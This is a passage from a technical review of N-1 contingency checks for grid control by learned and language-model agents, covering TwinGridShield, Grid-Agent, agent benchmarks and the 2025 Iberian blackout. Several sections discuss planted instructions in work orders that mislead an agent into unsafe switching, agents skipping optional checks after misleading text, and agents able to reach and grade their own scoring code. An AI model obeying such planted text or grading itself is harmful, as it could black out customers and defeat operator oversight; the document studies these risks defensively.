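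The choice of candidate actions also matters. De Jong's N-1 agent compared every action that passed the nominal filter. Hassouna's compared only the ten ranked highest by a neural network trained on simulations without outages, so a robust action ranked eleventh would never be checked. Hassouna's agent also dropped the N-1 criterion sooner. It reverted to nominal loading when the N-1 simulations all showed overloads, whereas de Jong's still chose the least bad N-1 result unless every option led to immediate collapse.

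### The cost in computing time

On the 14-substation grid, the greedy agent took an average of 0.68 seconds per decision and the N-1 agent took 4.7 seconds, about seven times as long. Both fit easily into a five-minute step, but the number of simulations grows with the number of actions multiplied by the number of contingencies. Hassouna's grid has 186 lines, 185 of which were on the contingency list. Screening all 2,030 actions would take 2,030 × (185 + 1) = 377,580 simulations per decision. Restricting the search to ten candidates reduces this to 1,860, which is why the researchers accepted the restriction despite its drawback.

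Checking a plan that an agent has already written takes less computation, because there are no alternatives to compare. One proposed action on the same grid needs 186 simulations. These experiments needed so much computation because they used the N-1 calculation to search for an action.

To replace most of the simulations with a learned approximation, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, trained a neural network to predict the highest loading after each action. On a 36-substation grid, their agent took 0.9 milliseconds per step, against 184 for exhaustive simulation, and earned about 95% of the reward that exhaustive simulation did. The predictions cover only the nominal case. If the same method worked for each of the 58 lines that this grid can lose without splitting, an N-1 ranking would take about 55 milliseconds instead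 of 11 seconds. This would require training the neural network on outages, and a full simulation should still confirm the chosen action, much as grid operators follow a fast DC screen with an AC calculation.

Dogoulis and Cordy also ran their agent on a 118-substation grid with an opponent. It survived 435 steps on average, compared with 718 for a version of the agent that won the 2023 competition. Van der Sar and colleagues report that the winning team chose its actions partly through an N-1 search. That search may explain little of the gap, because the comparison covers only five test weeks and Dogoulis and Cordy limited their agent to one action at a time where the rules allow several.

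### Ranking and veto

In de Jong and Hassouna's experiments, the agent uses the N-1 calculation to rank actions, not to veto them. It carries out the best available action even if that action would leave a line at 130% after an outage. A pre-execution check must instead decide whether to release a given action at all. The ten-point gain shows that N-1 results help an agent choose well, but it does not measure how often an N-1 veto would let through an action that breaks a limit (an unsafe acceptance) or reject a safe one (a false block).

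A strict veto would be unworkable on these grids. Hassouna and colleagues left line 93 off their list because earlier research had found that losing it inevitably starts a cascade within three steps. With that line on the list, every action, including doing nothing, would fail the test, because the grid does not meet the N-1 criterion and no topology action can make it do so.

Blocking an action also doesn't help if the alternative is no safer. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a nominal-case veto on a 14-substation grid after forced line outages. The veto lengthened a simple learned agent's average run from 50 to 158 steps out of 200, but peak loading still averaged 114% of the rating. The veto rejected about 24 actions per run, but once an outage has overloaded a line, rejecting a bad command does not remove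 the overload. An agent with better proposals completed all 200 steps and triggered the veto once every four runs. Malik gives two different accounts of what replaces a rejected action, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

A more practical rule compares the proposed action with doing nothing. De Jong's nominal check already does this, blocking an action only if the resulting loading would be an overload and worse than the present loading. Real operators use a similar standard for some contingencies. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) evaluates software for proposing topology actions on two European grids. The operators of one grid require a "do-not-make-it-worse" analysis of busbar failures, while the evaluation for the other currently omits these failures. Busbar failures matter because a single one can disconnect everything attached to the busbar.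 *Security-Constrained Substation Reconfiguration Considering Busbar and Coupler Contingencies* (2026) also considers failures of the couplers that join busbars.

The relative rule suits an agent trying to relieve an overload, because rejecting every imperfect remedy would leave the overload in place. It is too weak for optional work on a secure grid. E.ON, for example, could have left its line in service and delayed the ship. When doing nothing is safe, the check can require every state in the plan to meet the N-1 criterion.

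One form of absolute veto needs no simulation. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, De Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025) removed risky actions from the agent's options in advance. Their rule is that each busbar must have either no lines or at least two, because losing a busbar's only line would cut off every generator and load attached there.

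A substation with four lines and one load has five elements, which can be arranged on two interchangeable busbars in 2⁴ = 16 ways. One of these leaves the load with no line. Of the other 15, eight put a single line on a busbar, either by itself or with the load. The rule removes those eight and leaves seven. It reduces the number of actions from 178 to 73 on the 14-substation grid and from 58 to 24 on a five-substation grid.

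The rule has much less effect on bigger substations. With m lines, the share of arrangements that isolate one line is m / 2^(m−1), which is half for four lines but only 2% for ten. On the 36-substation grid, where one large substation accounts for almost all the possible actions, van der Sar and colleagues note that the rule allows nearly 99% of the actions. The rule is still a useful safeguard there, but it doesn't make the search much easier.

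De Mol and colleagues call the remaining actions structurally N-1 secure, meaning that a single line failure will not immediately cut off a generator or load. The rule does not check whether the other lines can carry the extra power. When an opponent attacked four selected lines on the 14-substation grid, a greedy agent restricted to these actions survived only 7.7% of the possible time on average, compared with 96% without the opponent. Preventing those failures would have required calculating flows for each outage and, on a grid this fragile, perhaps other remedies such as redispatch.

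## TwinGridShield, a pre-execution check on language-model grid commands

In the Grid2Op experiments, the software that calculated outages also chose the action. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) instead has a language model choose a command and a separate program decide only whether to release it. The paper describes a prototype of this program and tests it on a small simulated grid. The program checks each command before execution, but only for the nominal case.

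The system addresses a weakness of language models. A model can write a command in which every field is valid but which would black out part of a network, because the command's format doesn't show its physical effect. Rafy gives the example of a tampered work order that tells an agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code.

### How a command is released

The agent may propose four kinds of command: change a generator's output, open a branch (a line or transformer), disconnect a share of the load at a bus (a point where branches, generators and loads meet), or do nothing. It has no credentials for the equipment, so every command must go through the checker.

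The checker first confirms that the named equipment exists, that the required fields are there and that the numbers are in range. It then applies the command to a read-only copy of the current grid state and solves a DC power flow. In that calculation one generator, called the slack generator, makes up any difference between supply and demand. The checker compares the result with four sets of limits:

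- the network must remain in one piece and the equations must have a solution;
- no branch may exceed its rating;
- every generator must stay between its minimum and maximum output;
- disconnected load must stay within a total budget and a separate budget for critical loads.

If the predicted state passes, the command goes to the control system. Otherwise, the checker leaves the grid unchanged, lists the violated limits, and refers the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller. It also logs each decision in a chain of digests, so altering an entry later breaks the chain.

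With x for the current state, a for the command, f̂ for the prediction and S for the set of states within all the limits, the release rule is

G(x, a) = 1 if a is well formed and f̂(x, a) is in S, and 0 otherwise.

Rafy proves, under three assumptions, that no released command takes the grid outside S. Every request to the equipment must pass through G, the equipment must carry out only what G releases, and f̂ must exactly predict the quantities that S limits. Good access control can ensure the first two. The third is never quite true of a real grid, so the proof's practical value depends on how accurate f̂ is.

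### What the 1,000 trials tested

The test grid is the IEEE 14-bus case, a standard example with five generators and 20 branches. Rafy varied the load at random over 1,000 trials and checked one command in each. A random generator proposed the commands in place of a language model. It picked an unsafe command with probability 0.84 in 500 adverse trials, which represented an agent misled by planted instructions, and with probability 0.06 in 500 ordinary trials.

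The adverse trials produced 421 unsafe proposals. A format-only check released all 421, and a filter for suspicious phrases released 210. TwinGridShield released none, and it blocked no safe commands in the ordinary trials. Its median decision time was 0.18 milliseconds.

The zero is weak evidence of safety. Rafy labeled proposals unsafe using the same DC model, grid state, ratings and limits as the checker, so the unsafe proposals were exactly those the checker's own calculation put outside S, which it blocks. Any other result would have meant a programming error. Rafy describes the result as evidence that the code conforms to its own rule. The 84% is a setting of the experiment and doesn't measure how easily anyone can mislead a real model.

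The comparison with the text filter is more informative, though its result was also partly determined by the design. The filter recognised four visible markers, and two of the four styles of planted instruction contained none of them. A check on consequences does not depend on wording, so rephrasing the instruction can't get a harmful command past it, although an error in the checker's data can.

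### Errors in the checker's model

Rafy's second experiment kept the checker's model fixed and changed the grid used to judge the outcome. In one version, the true load at each bus differed from the measured load by a random amount up to a set percentage. In the other, every true rating was lower than the modelled rating by that percentage. The table gives the unsafe acceptance rate, which is the share of truly unsafe commands that the checker released.

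| Size of error | Loads off by up to this much | True ratings lower by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Rating errors are more harmful than load errors because they all go in the same direction, while load errors at different buses partly cancel. A 20% error is plausible. In the 2006 blackout, the relay at RWE's end of the overloaded line was set to trip 30% below E.ON's setting.

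The 30% figure shouldn't be applied to a real grid, because Rafy invented the branch ratings. The 14-bus case represents part of the American Electric Power system in February 1962, and according to the University of Washington's *14 Bus Power Flow Test Case* (1999), it has no line limits. Rafy gave each branch a rating of 1.35 times its flow in the base case, or 25 MW if that was higher. Lowering such a rating by 20% leaves 1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08 times the base flow, a margin of only 8%. In 159 of the 1,000 trials, the grid was then outside its limits before any command, and Rafy excluded those trials.

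The checker blocked no safe commands in these tests. In the tests with rating errors, it could not have done so, because the errors set its limits too high, and a command that breaks a limit also breaks any lower one. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many safe commands the checker would block if it used a safety margin to protect against bad ratings.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) did measure this, on a simulated local network with 26 solar installations. Each request was to let some of them export more power, which raises the voltage, and a request was unsafe if it pushed the voltage more than 5% above nominal. One of the checks Xia tested works like TwinGridShield but uses an AC power flow.

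With correct records, a version of this check that also tested the measurements for consistency approved 3% of unsafe requests. The basic check's rate rose to 44% when the records gave the wrong position for a switch, 43% when they put a solar unit on the wrong electrical phase, and 24% when they understated a line's impedance. An incorrectly recorded capacitor caused no unsafe approvals. The consistency tests eliminated the unsafe approvals caused by switch errors but only reduced the rate for phase errors from 43% to 42%. Deliberately falsified measurements defeated both versions almost completely.

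A voltage margin of 0.5% cut unsafe approvals under phase errors to 13% but rejected 51% of safe requests when the records were correct, and a margin of 1% rejected all of them. Xia deliberately placed every safe request within 1% of the limit, so these margins would reject a much smaller share of ordinary commands.

Getting evidence from outside the shared records was a better remedy. Xia's own check reads four customer meters near the solar units, adds the predicted rise to the measured voltage, and then carries out a quarter or half of the request to see whether the voltage responds as predicted. This reduced unsafe approvals under phase errors to 12%, but raised false blocks with correct records from 3% to 22%. The trial step works only for actions that can be done in part, such as raising a solar unit's output, and not for opening or closing a line.

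The DC model is another source of error, and Rafy's tests can't reveal it because he also used the DC model to judge the outcomes. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, by Chehade and Zhu, gives some idea of how much this error matters. They had a real language model choose which extra lines to open after a utility shuts off others to prevent wildfires, and trained it to copy a DC optimiser's solutions. The AC power flow failed in 6.7% of the test scenarios with the trained model's plans and in half of them with the untrained model's.

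### An N-1 version of the release rule

Rafy leaves contingency analysis and plans of several commands to future work. Adding the N-1 criterion to the rule is easy on paper. Let C be the contingency list and f̂_c(x, a) the predicted state after command a and the loss of component c, with c = 0 meaning that nothing is lost. The rule becomes

G_N-1(x, a) = 1 if a is well formed and f̂_c(x, a) is in S for c = 0 and for every c in C, and 0 otherwise.

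If the contingency list consists of the 20 branches, checking each command takes 21 power flows instead of one. At 0.18 milliseconds per power flow, that is about 4 milliseconds.

Accuracy is a greater worry on a large grid. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, tested a fast linear screen that applies outage factors to an AC solution for the intact grid. Manoharan raised the load on a 1,354-bus European test system until outages caused overloads. The linear screen predicted no overload for 97% of a group of contingencies that all caused overloads in the full AC calculation.

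Manoharan's solution is to run the AC calculation on a random sample of contingencies for each new operating point and use the results to decide which of the others are safe to skip. This reduced the number of AC calculations by 29 to 75%, and its guarantee holds however poor the linear screen is. But the guarantee only caps the share of skipped contingencies that break a limit. It doesn't show that each one is safe. The experiments allowed a share of 15%, which is far too loose for a check meant to stop a command if even one outage would be dangerous.

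Even if the predictions are exact, the N-1 rule fails on Rafy's own test grid because it blocks every command, including the command to do nothing. The figures below are an original calculation, not Rafy's. They use the public case data that a user posted in reply to Yunus in the MathWorks forum thread *IEEE 14 bus Power flow code*.

Only one branch connects bus 8 to the rest of the network. Losing it splits the network, and none of the four kinds of command can build or close a second connection, so the predicted state fails the connectivity test whatever the agent proposes. This result depends partly on how the test defines failure, since bus 8 has no load and its generator produces no active power in the base case. A better test would measure the load that an outage cuts off, which is zero here.

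The second failure is harder to eliminate by changing a definition. Total load is 259 MW. The generator at bus 2 supplies 40 MW, and the slack generator at bus 1 supplies the other 219 MW, which flows out of bus 1 through two branches.

| Branch | Base flow (MW) | Rating, 1.35 × base flow (MW) | Flow if the other branch is lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus 1 to bus 2 | 147.8 | 199.6 | 219 |
| Bus 1 to bus 5 | 71.2 | 96.1 | 219 |

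Neither branch can carry all the power leaving bus 1. Even at the lowest load in the study, about 160 MW leaves the bus, far more than the branch to bus 5 could carry alone.

The ratings made this inevitable. When two branches carry all the power from a bus, one can take over from the other only if 1.35 times its own flow covers the total. It must therefore already carry at least 74% of the total, which can't be true of both branches. Unless the 25 MW minimum applies, at least one of the two losses must cause an overload. The result therefore doesn't show that the real grid of 1962 was insecure. A strict veto has the same problem here as on the 118-substation competition grid.

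When the strict rule rejects a command, the system does nothing, even though the rule also rejects the command to do nothing. Chehade and Zhu also fall back on doing nothing when none of the model's plans passes, but on this grid the strict rule would block every redispatch that made an outage less dangerous.

### Blocking only what gets worse

One workaround is to remove the failing outages from the contingency list, as Hassouna and colleagues did with line 93. The check would then ignore those outages even when a command made them more dangerous. For example, shutting down the generator at bus 2 would raise the output of bus 1 from 219 to 259 MW. Every branch would stay within its rating as long as nothing failed, but losing the branch to bus 2 would put 259 MW on another branch rated at 96.

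The alternative is to keep every outage on the list and compare the command with doing nothing. For each contingency c and branch k, let v_ck be the overload in megawatts, or zero if the flow is within the rating. Let d_c be the load that the contingency cuts off. The rule is then to release a well-formed command only if, for c = 0 and for every c in C,

v_ck(with the command) ≤ v_ck(doing nothing) for every branch k, and

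d_c(with the command) ≤ d_c(doing nothing).

The limits on generator output and deliberate load-shedding are unchanged. Doing nothing now passes because it is the baseline for comparison. Bus 8 no longer affects the result, because isolating it cuts off no load either way. Shutting down the generator at bus 2 fails the check.

Opening the branch between buses 9 and 10 shows why both parts of the comparison are necessary. Buses 10 and 11 together use 12.5 MW, which reaches them through bus 9 and bus 6. If the agent opens the branch from bus 9, all 12.5 MW comes over the branch from bus 6 to bus 11, which is rated at 25 MW, and no other branch is overloaded. TwinGridShield would release the command. Before the command, losing the branch from bus 6 would have broken no limit, but afterwards it would black out buses 10 and 11. A rule that checked only for overloads would miss this, because disconnecting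 load lowers the flows elsewhere.

On a grid that meets the N-1 criterion, every v and d on the right-hand side is zero, so the rule becomes the strict one. An agent therefore can't use up a secure grid's reserve for optional work. The same protection applies on an insecure grid, because after the command the grid must still be able to survive every outage it can survive now.

Under this rule, a release means only that the command would not increase the danger from any listed outage. The grid may still be unable to survive the next failure. On the 14-bus grid, for example, losing the branch to bus 2 remains as dangerous as before. The checker should therefore report existing violations along with its decision, so that nobody mistakes a release for proof that the grid is secure.

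It also blocks some commands that a sensible operator would want. Suppose the agent proposes to raise the generator at bus 2 from 40 to 100 MW, which lowers the output of bus 1 to 159 MW. All flows stay within their ratings in the nominal case. These are three of the outages:

| Branch lost | Branch that takes the strain | Rating (MW) | Flow, doing nothing (MW) | Flow, with redispatch (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
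| 1 to 2 | 1 to 5 | 96.1 | 219.0 | 159.0 |
| 1 to 5 | 1 to 2 | 199.6 | 219.0 | 159.0 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 to 5 | 55.3 | 65.4 | 71.5 |

The redispatch removes one overload and reduces the worst one by 60 MW, but the rule blocks it because a third overload grows by 6 MW. This will happen often, since changing a generator's output shifts the flow on almost every line in a connected grid. The more outages a grid already cannot withstand, the fewer useful commands the rule allows.

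A check that added up the overloads would approve this redispatch, because the total across the three outages falls from about 152 to 79 MW. But it could also approve a plan that makes many small improvements while creating one severe new danger, and a megawatt of overload isn't equally harmful everywhere. It seems better to keep the strict comparison for automatic release and send mixed cases to a person with a table like the one above. TwinGridShield can already refer such cases.

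A small tolerance would stop the rule from blocking a command because of an increase of a hundredth of a megawatt, but many small increases could then add up over a long plan. Comparing every step with the grid's state before the plan began would prevent this. The rule would still ignore how the grid reached that state, so if a person approves an exception and a line opens, the weakened grid becomes the standard for the next plan. Exceptions should therefore expire, or the checker should keep comparing plans with the grid as it was before the exception.

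### Grid-Agent's validation step

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system, already makes a comparison of this kind, but only for the nominal case. It uses a language model to repair a grid that already has overloads, voltages outside their limits or buses cut off from supply. The model writes a multi-step plan that may open or close switches, add batteries or reduce load. Other parts of the system run the plan on a copy of the network with a power-flow solver, then check whether it has removed the violations without creating new ones. If the plan has not improved the state, the system restores the copy and asks for another plan.

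Rafy lists Grid-Agent's safeguard as an "LM sandbox", which understates it, because the language model proposes the steps but a conventional solver calculates their effects. Grid-Agent also handles whole plans, which TwinGridShield does not, and it can accept partial progress. TwinGridShield would reject any command that left an overload in place, even one that halved the overload.

Zhang and colleagues describe no N-1 test in Grid-Agent to check whether the grid can withstand the loss of a component, so a plan that cured an overload by leaving two buses on a single branch would pass validation. Four of the six language models they tried repaired every test scenario, and the weakest repaired 44%, but these figures count only violations in the nominal case and don't show whether the repaired grids had become more fragile. Other language-model agents run the contingency analysis themselves,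 but the agent still decides how to act on the results.

The choice of rule also matters outside transmission grids, as one of Grid-Agent's test networks shows. That network has 69 buses and 68 lines, the fewest that can connect them all, so it has no loops and losing any line disconnects part of it. The strict N-1 rule would reject every plan for such a network. The no-worsening rule could still release a plan that moved load closer to the source and reject one that put more load behind a single line.

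## Language-model agents that run the contingency analysis themselves

TwinGridShield and Grid-Agent both calculate a command's effects outside the language model. Another design gives the model a power-flow solver as a tool and lets it decide which outages to simulate, so the agent that proposes a plan also screens it. The safety of this design depends largely on the length of the contingency list. If a computer can simulate every outage on the list, letting the agent choose only adds a way to miss one. A list too long to simulate in full requires some selection, which an agent might do well.

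### A search for the worst double outages

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find the worst double outages on a grid with 39 buses and 46 branches. There are 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 possible double outages. The agent may simulate 80 of them with a DC power flow and then submits the 20 it considers worst. An outage's severity is the sum of the overloads it causes, plus a penalty if it splits the grid. The test covers eight operating points, with different loads and generation on the same grid.

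Two tools help the agent decide what to simulate, and using them does not count toward the limit of 80 simulations. One ranks pairs of lines by how heavily loaded they are before any outage. The other estimates the flows after an outage, using factors such as the line outage distribution factor (LODF). The main score is evidence-backed recall, the share of the true twenty worst contingencies that the agent both simulated and submitted.

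| Method | Simulations used | Evidence-backed recall (%) | Worst case found, as % of the true worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script: rank by existing loading | 80 | 51.9 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30.0 | 96.1 |
| Script: mix of three rankings | 80 | 22.5 | 100 |
| Script: approximate outage screen | 80 | 8.1 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8.1 | 90.3 |
| Random choice | 80 | 7.9 | 93.2 |
| Command-R | 19 | 1.9 | 95.7 |
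| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 1.3 | 83.0 |

Ranking by existing loading found about ten of the worst twenty contingencies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found six. GPT-5.5's results also varied more across the eight operating points, with a standard deviation of 21.4 percentage points, against 2.4 for the loading ranking. The difference in the number found is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although all eight operating points come from one grid.

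GPT-5.5 had access to the ranking that beat it as one of its tools, and could have scored about 52% by simulating the top 80 pairs on that list. Qwen3.5 did follow a list in this way, but it used the approximate outage screen, which did no better than random choice, and their scores are identical. Command-R simulated 13% of the worst twenty but submitted a report at only one of the eight operating points.

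None of the language models attempted a mitigation, although all could call a redispatch tool. A script that used the tool reduced the average severity of the worst twenty outages by 7.7%.

Mylonas and colleagues released the benchmark in June 2026. Newer models have appeared since then, but no later scores on this test seem to have been published, so the 30% is GPT-5.5's score, not an estimate of current models' performance.

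### False-safe claims

Mylonas and colleagues call a conclusion false-safe if an agent treats a dangerous case as safe without a calculation to support it. Their false-safe rate is the share of dangerous cases that the agent did not both simulate and submit. They count the most severe 5% of double outages as dangerous, which is 52 cases per operating point. The agent can submit only 20 cases, so even a perfect agent would leave out 32, and the rate cannot fall below about 62%. The paper reports no values for this rate.

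A list of the twenty worst cases can help an engineer decide where to reinforce a grid, but it is a poor basis for releasing a command. Under a strict rule, one dangerous case is enough to reject a plan, and even random selection found a case on average 93% as severe as the true worst. The no-worsening rule is more demanding because it requires comparing every contingency with and without the command. If the agent skips a pair of lines, the command could make that double outage more dangerous without anyone noticing.

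### Single outages leave nothing to choose

The same grid has only 46 possible single outages, so an agent with 80 simulations can test all of them and the nominal case, which takes 47. Because the agent doesn't have to choose which outages to test, the low scores in the table are weak evidence about N-1 screening. The benchmark defines an easier level in which the agent receives a list of single contingencies, but the published results cover only double outages.

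A two-step plan would need 94 simulations, more than the budget allows. The budget is a rule of the test, not a computing limit. At 0.18 milliseconds each, the time Rafy's checker took per decision on a smaller grid, 94 simulations would take 17 milliseconds, and simulating all 1,035 double outages would take about a fifth of a second. The benchmark's scoring program does simulate all 1,035. Choosing which outages to simulate becomes a real problem on larger grids. A grid with 1,000 components has about half a million pairs and 166 million triples.

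### Agents asked for an N-1 analysis

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) gives an agent the whole N-1 analysis as a single tool. One call removes each line and transformer in turn and solves an AC power flow for each outage. The language model then uses the results to rank the most critical components, weighing overloads, low voltages and lost load without a fixed formula. The tool can therefore cover every outage without relying on the model to check each one, but the ranking depends on the model's judgement.

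Jin and colleagues asked six models for the five most critical lines on a 118-bus grid. Five models gave the same lines and a maximum overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini replaced one of the lines and reported 165%. The runs took between 25 and 93 seconds. There was no reference answer, so the experiment measured agreement and speed, not accuracy. Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Mini may have found stress that the others missed, but it may also have reported an overload that doesn't exist.

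A log in the paper's appendix casts doubt on both figures. In it, an analysis of all 186 single outages on the 118-bus grid found no overloads. In two outages the agent examined more closely, the highest loading was about 4.5% of the rating. A likely reason, given by Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026) in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, is that the standard test grids GridMind used have practically unlimited line capacity. Tests on such grids cannot show whether an agent would notice a real overload.

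A harder test used a grid built with tighter limits. The agent had to connect a 50 MW load and then test all single outages around the three nearest buses. It had no ready-made function for this sequence and produced no results. With GPT-5.4, it used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, mostly on working out what counts as a contingency, and never sent a contingency to the solver.

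In a later experiment, the agents did test outages but stopped too early. Konjicija and Peleš (2026), in *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, told four models to "systematically test" single-line outages on a 200-bus grid with 246 branches. Each model had one run of up to 20 rounds. All four found the outage that raised costs most. Two other outages were more serious because each left no way to run the generators within the grid's limits. Every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6 found one of these, and none found the other.

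Konjicija and Peleš suspect that the models stopped too early in a list of lines ranked by loading, and say a broader sweep would have found the missing case. A plain power flow took about 0.02 seconds in their system, so 246 power flows would take about five seconds, less than the 20 to 30 seconds a language model needed for one reply. Finding outages with no feasible solution requires a slower optimisation, but 246 cases is still a small number to check. The models already had instructions to test systematically, so better wording alone may not guarantee full coverage.

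Agents are much more reliable when someone else supplies the list of faults. In *AgentiGrid*, Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues (2026) named up to four faults on a 10,000-bus grid and asked newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to simulate them. In all 120 sessions, the agent issued exactly the requested commands, and its pass or fail verdicts matched the computed results. However, two of the written reports attached a voltage to the wrong bus and so gave a voltage drop of 2.6% of nominal when the true drop was 15.9%. Software that releases commands should therefore read the solver's output directly rather than the agent's summary of it.

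### The case for a fixed program outside the agent

For single outages, the simplest reliable screen is a program that loops over the contingency list and simulates every entry. Its results can still be wrong if the list, the ratings or the grid model is wrong, but the program won't skip an outage because the outage looked unimportant.

Separating the screening from the agent also prevents one mistake from affecting both the plan and its check. If an agent wrongly treats a line as out of service, it may write a plan that depends on that error and then omit the line's loss from its own screening. A separate program that takes its contingency list and grid state from the operator would still simulate the loss.

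The agent must also be unable to change the list, the ratings or the result. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) addresses the same problem in scoring agents. An agent with access to the computer's files could find the scoring program and grade its own answers, even if told not to. Trashchenkov concludes that the separation must be "structural rather than instructional", and runs each agent where it cannot reach the scoring code. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar division for grid software in general: the language model plans and explains, a trusted solver computes, and a separate check determines which results to report.

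The best evidence that this separation may be unnecessary comes from a further experiment by Xia, who gave two Claude models the same checker either as an optional tool or as a requirement. When it was optional, Haiku 5.5 used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Making it mandatory did not reduce violations. In 164 unsafe requests, Haiku caused 10 violations with the optional checker and 12 with the mandatory one, while Sonnet caused 11 and 14, respectively. The checker had wrongly approved nearly all of these cases.

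Requiring the check therefore matters mainly when the agent isn't already careful. For a script that never called the checker, the requirement prevented all 72 violations, but only by blocking every request. In Xia's other tests, misleading text in the agent's data sometimes led a model to skip an optional check. Operators can't predict when that will happen, so the requirement is reasonable where a wrong command could black out part of a grid. It reduced the useful work that the two models completed by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

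### Searching where the list is too long

A fixed loop stops being practical when there are too many cases, as with double outages on a large grid, or when each case takes too long. For example, studying the grid's behaviour in the seconds after a short circuit requires a simulation through time instead of a single power flow. In Tsybina and colleagues' tests on the 10,000-bus grid, four such simulations running in parallel took about 78 seconds on one workstation. At that rate, an operator who repeats the analysis every 15 minutes could cover only about 46 faults. More computers would help, but a large grid has thousands of possible fault locations, and each fault can last for different lengths of time.

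Agents have done well on a small version of this problem. In *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten possible short circuits and a record of earlier simulations, and let them simulate three. To succeed, an agent had to pick the three worst, recognise that one of them made the grid unstable, and test possible remedies. In ten runs each, four of the stronger models succeeded nine or ten times, Claude Haiku 4.5 seven times, and a small Qwen model never. Picking three at random would find the right set once in 120 tries on average. The two weaker models failed mainly because they had trouble operating the simulator, not because they misjudged severity. However, the prompt set out the work in seven steps, and choosing from ten faults is much easier than choosing from thousands.

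Agents can also help fix the problems a screen finds. Rojas and colleagues report that an agent working with a solver repaired 17 of 39 contingency cases and reduced total violations by 52%. Because the other 22 cases were not repaired, a program should repeat the full screen on any repair before releasing it.

These results favour giving the two jobs to different software. A fixed program should run the complete N-1 list and make the release decision. An agent can use the remaining time to look for dangerous double outages or short circuits. If it finds one, the program should repeat the calculation and add the case to the list if the result confirms the danger. A search that finds nothing should not count towards approval, because the agent may have missed a dangerous case.

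With this arrangement, poor choices by the agent waste computing time but can't weaken the N-1 screen. Simple rules should also choose some of the simulations, since ranking by existing loading beat every language model in Mylonas and colleagues' comparison.

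## The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 and failures outside the list

Simulating every loss on a contingency list gives no warning of an event that the list can't describe. Such an event blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, more than 50 million people lost power. The grid's operators are required to follow the N-1 criterion.

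The European grid operators' association, now called ENTSO-E, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators to investigate. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the panel's conclusion that many factors interacted to raise the voltage quickly, and that generators then disconnected one after another. It describes the blackout as the first of its kind.

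### From oscillations to collapse

The voltage on a transmission grid depends largely on reactive power. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A line supplies reactive power whenever it is live and also absorbs an amount that grows with its current, so a lightly loaded line raises the voltage.

Power and voltage oscillated twice in the half hour before the collapse. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure, connecting more lines, reducing exports and switching a direct-current link to constant power. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) records that this stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had lowered the voltage.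 By 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's briefing *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

The table combines the times and figures from that briefing and Power Magazine.

| Time | Event | Generation disconnected (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Oscillation at 0.63 cycles per second | – |
| 12:19–12:22 | Oscillation at 0.2 cycles per second | – |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW; smaller wind and solar units lose 208 MW; net demand on local grids rises by 317 MW | – |
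| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip | 727 |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | – |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | – |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops and the grid collapses | – |

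Most of the renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output:

reactive power absorbed = output × tan(arccos(power factor))

A plant absorbing reactive power at a power factor of 0.98 takes in 0.203 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) for each megawatt it generates. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that the 500 MW cut in output therefore removed about 100 Mvar of absorption while the voltage was already rising. The Granada transformer removed another 165 Mvar when it tripped. The voltage rose further, and more plants disconnected and stopped absorbing reactive power.

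The three large disconnections removed 2,010 MW in 21 seconds. Continental Europe keeps reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so a check that counted only megawatts would have raised no alarm. The automatic defences were also built for a shortage of power. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish transmission grid operator Red Eléctrica, explains that these defences cut off demand as the frequency fell, which unloaded the lines and raised the voltage further.

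### Whether the grid met the criterion beforehand

ENTSO-E's briefings on the two reports give no N-1 result for that day, so the evidence is second-hand. Red Eléctrica (2026), in a statement on the final report, writes that the panel found every analysis had shown the system meeting all the security criteria in the rules, which would include N-1. The trade publication Power Peak Digest cites the factual report as saying that a regional coordination centre found no N-1 violations in operational planning. Red Eléctrica has an interest in this account, but the two versions agree and nothing in the briefings contradicts them.

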